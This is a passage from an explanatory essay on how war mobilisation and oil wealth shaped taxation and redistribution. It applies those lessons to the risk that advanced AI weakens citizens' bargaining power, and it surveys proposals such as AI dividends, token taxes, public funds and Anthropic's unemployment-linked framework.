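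Scheve and Stasavage think people came to see high taxes on the rich as fair compensation because governments conscripted young men but not wealth, and factory owners profited from war orders. In British parliamentary speeches about fair taxation, the share of arguments based on compensation rose from less than 6 percent before the war to 62 percent during it. In Stanford News' *Higher taxes for the rich driven by mass mobilizations, changing beliefs*, Scheve says democracies that mobilised raised taxes on the rich much more than non-democracies did.

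Hemel suspects that bargaining power mattered more than persuasion. Armies needed huge numbers of men, and most of them came from poor and middle-income families, so those families could demand a lot in return. He admits that neither explanation accounts for what happened after the wars. The top American tax rate stayed above 90 percent for more than a decade after the Korean War, then fell to 70 percent just as the United States was sending more troops to Vietnam.

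The effect of mobilisation varied between countries. Haffert (2019), in *War mobilization or war destruction?*, found that countries with heavy war damage raised top tax rates much less, because their governments wanted private money for rebuilding. Dorr and Shin (2020), in *War, inequality, and taxation*, conclude that mass warfare raised taxes on the rich only where elites lacked the resources to prevent it.

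A high top tax rate also doesn't give ordinary households more money, especially if the government spends the revenue on artillery shells. *Income taxes and redistribution in the early twentieth century* (Torregrosa-Hetland and Sabaté, 2022) examines what people at every income level paid in Sweden, Britain and the United States, and finds that income taxes redistributed more over the period. Sweden fought in neither world war, so a country could make its income taxes more redistributive without going to war.

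Households probably gained more from the growth of government as a whole. In the countries Scheve and Stasavage studied, tax revenue averaged 9 percent of national output in 1900, 20 percent in 1950 and eventually 43 percent. Top tax rates fell during the later part of that growth, but governments kept paying for schools, pensions and health care long after they stopped raising mass armies.

Scheve and Stasavage don't expect the old top tax rates to return, because drones and precision weapons have made mass armies unnecessary. The AI race requires even fewer recruits. It depends on chips, electricity and several thousand highly paid engineers, so most families have nothing comparable to military service to bargain with.

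### Oil and the resource curse

Some governments already have large incomes that depend little on their people's work. Political scientists call a country a rentier state if its government gets most of its income from a resource such as oil. The "resource curse" is the theory that this kind of wealth tends to make countries poorer, less democratic or more violent than they would otherwise be.

Michael Ross, a political scientist, compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001). Countries that depended more on oil exports tended to be less democratic, even after accounting for differences in income. Ross suggested three reasons. Oil money lets a government tax lightly and spend generously, which weakens public demands for a say in government. It also pays for police and soldiers. And oil can make a country rich without the schooling and industrial work that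 have helped people elsewhere to organise.

In *The Oil Curse* (2012), Ross calculated that since 1980 oil producers had been 50 percent more likely than other countries to have authoritarian governments. But he found that their economies had grown about as fast as those of other countries in the long run.

Comparisons between countries can mislead, because oil producers may have been different before they found oil. Saudi Arabia, for example, was already a monarchy. In a 2011 study, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo therefore compared each country with its own past, using data that go back as far as 1800. They found that countries generally didn't become less democratic when their income from oil and minerals rose.

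Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that the harm began only in the 1970s, when governments took control of oil fields from foreign companies that had kept much of the profit. This makes sense, since oil money can't replace taxes if the government doesn't receive it. However, a starting date that researchers choose after seeing the data is weaker evidence than one they predict in advance.

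Governments with similar oil incomes have treated their people very differently. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025), a series of essays on AI and power, quotes Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both countries received slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had had the same autocratic ruler since the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality was still 109 per thousand in 2010, and most people lived in extreme poverty. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI use, is therefore wrong to list Oman among countries where most citizens live in abject poverty.

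Eibl and Hertog argue that autocrats spend oil money on welfare when they fear a revolt. Oman's sultan came to power during a rebellion, so he had good reason to win people over.

Norway had a different reason to share its oil wealth. It was already a stable democracy with honest officials, working courts and a critical press when companies found large amounts of oil off its coast in 1969. A study by Masi and Ricciuti, cited by Drago and Laine, found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. Norwegians also kept working and paying high taxes, so their government never depended on oil alone.

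### If the state no longer needs its people

Drago and Laine fear that advanced AI could do to rich countries what oil did to Equatorial Guinea. In their account, companies replace office workers with cheaper, better AI, then manual workers with robots. Governments then get most of their revenue from companies that make or use AI, so educating a child no longer brings in more tax. People without jobs can't strike, and governments with automated police and armies needn't fear them. A government that still pays for good schools and generous benefits might fall behind rivals that spend the money on AI.

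They expect this "intelligence curse" to be worse than the oil curse. An oil state still needs people to run its ministries and guard its palaces, and it has a reason to develop other industries before the oil runs out. AI could do the guarding, and because AI won't run out, a state that lives off it would not have the same reason to develop other industries.

Kulveit and colleagues describe a similar danger that doesn't require selfish rulers. Officials might let AI draft laws, assess benefit claims and direct the police simply because it did them well. Elections would continue, but voters would have less influence over what the government did. People might lose this influence and still be richer than before, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. In the worse case, absolute disempowerment, people would struggle to afford food and land because AI systems outbid them.

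International rivalry could speed this up. A country that insisted on human officers and officials might lose to one that didn't, so governments would feel pressure to hand more decisions to machines. Winning a race could then increase a country's income while weakening its people's claim to a share.

Most of this hasn't happened. Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes supplied only 11.5 percent of government revenue in the average OECD country in 2022. In the United States, taxes on personal income and payrolls bring in more than four-fifths of federal revenue. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) predicts that AI will eventually automate all essential work, but acknowledges that physical work may take longer to automate than mental work.

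Pay could also rise while workers' share of income falls. If total income grows from $100 to $150 while workers' share falls from 60 to 50 percent, their pay rises from $60 to $75. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) estimates that a technology that reduced workers' share would raise wages in all twelve industrial economies it covers. The estimate assumes that companies compete, so it wouldn't hold if a few AI companies used their market power to take a larger share.

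People who neither work nor fight can still have political power. The American government pays about $1.5 trillion a year in Social Security, mostly to retirees, and few politicians dare to cut it because retirees vote. But retirees paid into the system for decades, and today's workers expect the same benefits when they retire, so people who had never found a job might have fewer allies.

The Gulf states are another difficulty for the theory. Foreigners hold more than nine in ten jobs in Qatar, yet the state gives free schooling, health care and well-paid public jobs to its citizens, whose labour it needs much less. These benefits depend more on citizenship than on economic usefulness. Drago and Laine accept that oil states vary, but they doubt that autocrats with AI would be as generous as Oman's sultan, because surveillance and drones could protect them from revolt. They conclude that democracy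 is probably necessary for people to share in the gains.

Cheap AI might strengthen democracy. *Building Political Superintelligence* cites research that found that Americans who got more local newspaper coverage knew more about their representatives, and that those representatives worked harder. An AI assistant that explained a budget to every voter might have a similar effect. The Digitalist Papers' *Misunderstanding AI's Democracy Problem* (2026) adds that a candidate with little money could use AI to make advertisements and talk to voters.

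But the same article points out that AI helps every political actor, including foreign spies who spread disinformation. A government also has police files, tax records and far more computing power than its critics. Citizens would gain most if they could run capable models themselves, since a government can order a company to withdraw a model, as the US government did in June 2026.

People may also resist long before they lose their influence. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe a society sliding towards disaster without serious opposition. He expects the prospect of advanced AI to provoke political movements and conflict that could slow, divert or reverse its spread. Such resistance would make a smooth decline less likely, although a conflict could also end in repression.

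If workers expect to lose bargaining power, they have a reason to use that power now to secure a share of AI income. The vote once served a similar purpose, and a public fund might too.

### What Alaska and Norway do with oil money

In 1976 Alaskans amended their state constitution to save at least a quarter of the state's oil royalties and similar income in the Alaska Permanent Fund. Since 1982 the state has used the fund's earnings to pay a yearly dividend to nearly every resident, including children. The payment was $3,284 in 2022 and $1,000 in 2025.

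The economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu studied whether such payments discourage work by comparing Alaska with a weighted mix of other states whose employment had followed a similar path before 1982. They found no effect on the share of Alaskans with a job, although the share working part time rose by 1.8 percentage points. They suggest that people spent their dividends locally, which created jobs and offset any tendency to work less. Because the dividend is only one or two thousand dollars, these results may not hold for payments large enough to live on.

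Matthew Berman and Random Reamey of the University of Alaska Anchorage estimated in 2016 that the dividend lifted 15,000 to 25,000 people a year above the poverty line, or about 2 to 3 percent of the state's population. An equal payment matters most to poor families because it is a larger share of their income. For a family of four, $4,000 is 10 percent of an income of $40,000 but only 1 percent of an income of $400,000.

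Alaska's constitution protects the fund's savings but not the dividend. After oil prices fell, Governor Bill Walker cut the 2016 payment roughly in half, and the state's supreme court ruled the next year that politicians could set the amount in each budget. The 2025 dividend was $1,000, the same as the first one in 1982, but it bought less than a third as much.

Norway taxes oil companies' profits at 78 percent, puts its oil revenue into a fund that invests abroad, and aims to spend no more than about 3 percent of the fund each year. Drago and Laine value the fund at over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person. Three percent of $300,000 is $9,000 a year for each Norwegian, which parliament spends through the national budget on things such as hospitals, schools and pensions instead of sending citizens cheques.

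Norway's sovereign wealth fund counts Nvidia and Microsoft among its largest holdings, so Norwegians already gain from the AI boom even though their country doesn't lead in AI. Each Norwegian's part of those gains doesn't depend on personal wealth, whereas most of the money Americans make from AI stocks goes to wealthy households.

Copying either system nationally would take a fund of $8.5 trillion to pay each of 340 million Americans $1,000 a year from a 4 percent return. That is several times the size of Norway's fund.

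### Proposals for sharing income from AI

In June 2026, Anthropic published a framework that links government action to the unemployment rate (Anthropic, 2026). The framework doesn't specify tax rates, and the company says it isn't ready to advocate specific policies for the most severe case.

| Unemployment | Main measures | Who might pay |
|---|---|---|
| About 5% | Investment accounts, wage insurance, retraining | Government, with AI companies' shares possibly funding some accounts |
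| About 10% | Longer unemployment benefits, payments to people who have used them up | Government |
| Above historical peaks | Possibly a basic income or a public AI fund | Possibly investors, consumers or AI users and companies, through new taxes |

Wage insurance pays workers who take a lower-paid job part of their lost wages for a limited time. Anthropic reports that it worked well in the United States but less well in Canada and Germany. If unemployment reached 10 percent, the company would also support rules to slow the replacement of workers, provided they applied to every firm. Anthropic would start the investment accounts early because they need years to grow.

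American unemployment reached about 25 percent in the 1930s, so a government that waited for unemployment to pass that record before redistributing on a large scale could leave millions of people without enough to live on. By then, workers would also have lost much of their bargaining power. *Position* argues for passing a tax on AI before that happens.

*Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay published the same month by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggests paying for a basic income through taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher tax on capital gains. But paying every American adult $1,000 a month would cost about $3.2 trillion a year, more than half of what the federal government now collects. If AI companies sold $200 billion of services a year in the United States, a 10 percent tax on those sales would raise $20 billion a year, or about $74 per adult. A generous basic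 income would be affordable only if AI made the economy much larger or the government raised taxes well beyond the AI industry.

Other proposals would tax AI use directly. Brookings lists taxes on tokens, the small units of text that models process, alongside public wealth funds and wider share ownership. A fixed tax per token is hard to set well when prices are falling. A $1 tax per million tokens adds 10 percent to what customers pay when the price is $10, but doubles it if competition cuts the price to $1.

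Little of this is law. In July 2025 Congress created investment accounts for children, with $1,000 from the government for each American child born from 2025 to 2028. At 5 percent a year after inflation, that $1,000 would grow to about $2,400 in 18 years, which would help pay for a course but not replace a wage. Senator Kelly's proposed trust fund for workers is still a bill, and the United States has no national AI dividend or token tax.

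Anthropic has an interest in how people see these ideas. It filed a draft for a stock market listing in early June, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. The promise of a basic income might make voters more willing to accept AI that replaces them, and accounts that held AI companies' shares would give millions of people a reason to want those companies to profit. But some of the taxes Amodei suggests would fall on Anthropic and its shareholders. The company has also committed $200 million, which Fortune (2026) reports is for policy research, not for people who lose their jobs.

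### Taxing profits that can move

Norway can tax oil profits at 78 percent because companies can't move the oil fields to another country. But an AI company can assign the rights to its models to a subsidiary in another country and report much of its profit there. If it moves $10 billion in annual profit from a country with a 30 percent tax to one with a 15 percent tax, it saves $1.5 billion a year.

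To limit this, more than 130 countries accepted a 15 percent minimum tax on large companies in 2021, but in January 2026 they agreed to exempt American multinationals from its main rules. Countries that import AI can tax sales instead, although the leading country may retaliate. Canada dropped a 3 percent tax on large technology companies' digital revenue in June 2025 after Trump broke off trade talks over it.

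The leading country has more power to tax these companies, but a race gives it a reason not to. A company can threaten to build its next data centre abroad and warn that the tax will help China. That threat is weaker if the company needs American chips, engineers and customers, and a tax on unusually high profits needn't stop an investment that would still pay well after tax. Drago and Laine's fear that a generous country would fall behind applies mainly to taxes high enough to reduce investment.

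Public ownership avoids part of the problem, because a shareholder benefits from a company's profits wherever the company reports them. In August 2025 the American government took about 10 percent of the chipmaker Intel in return for grants it had mostly promised already. Any gain will go to the Treasury, and no law reserves a share for households.
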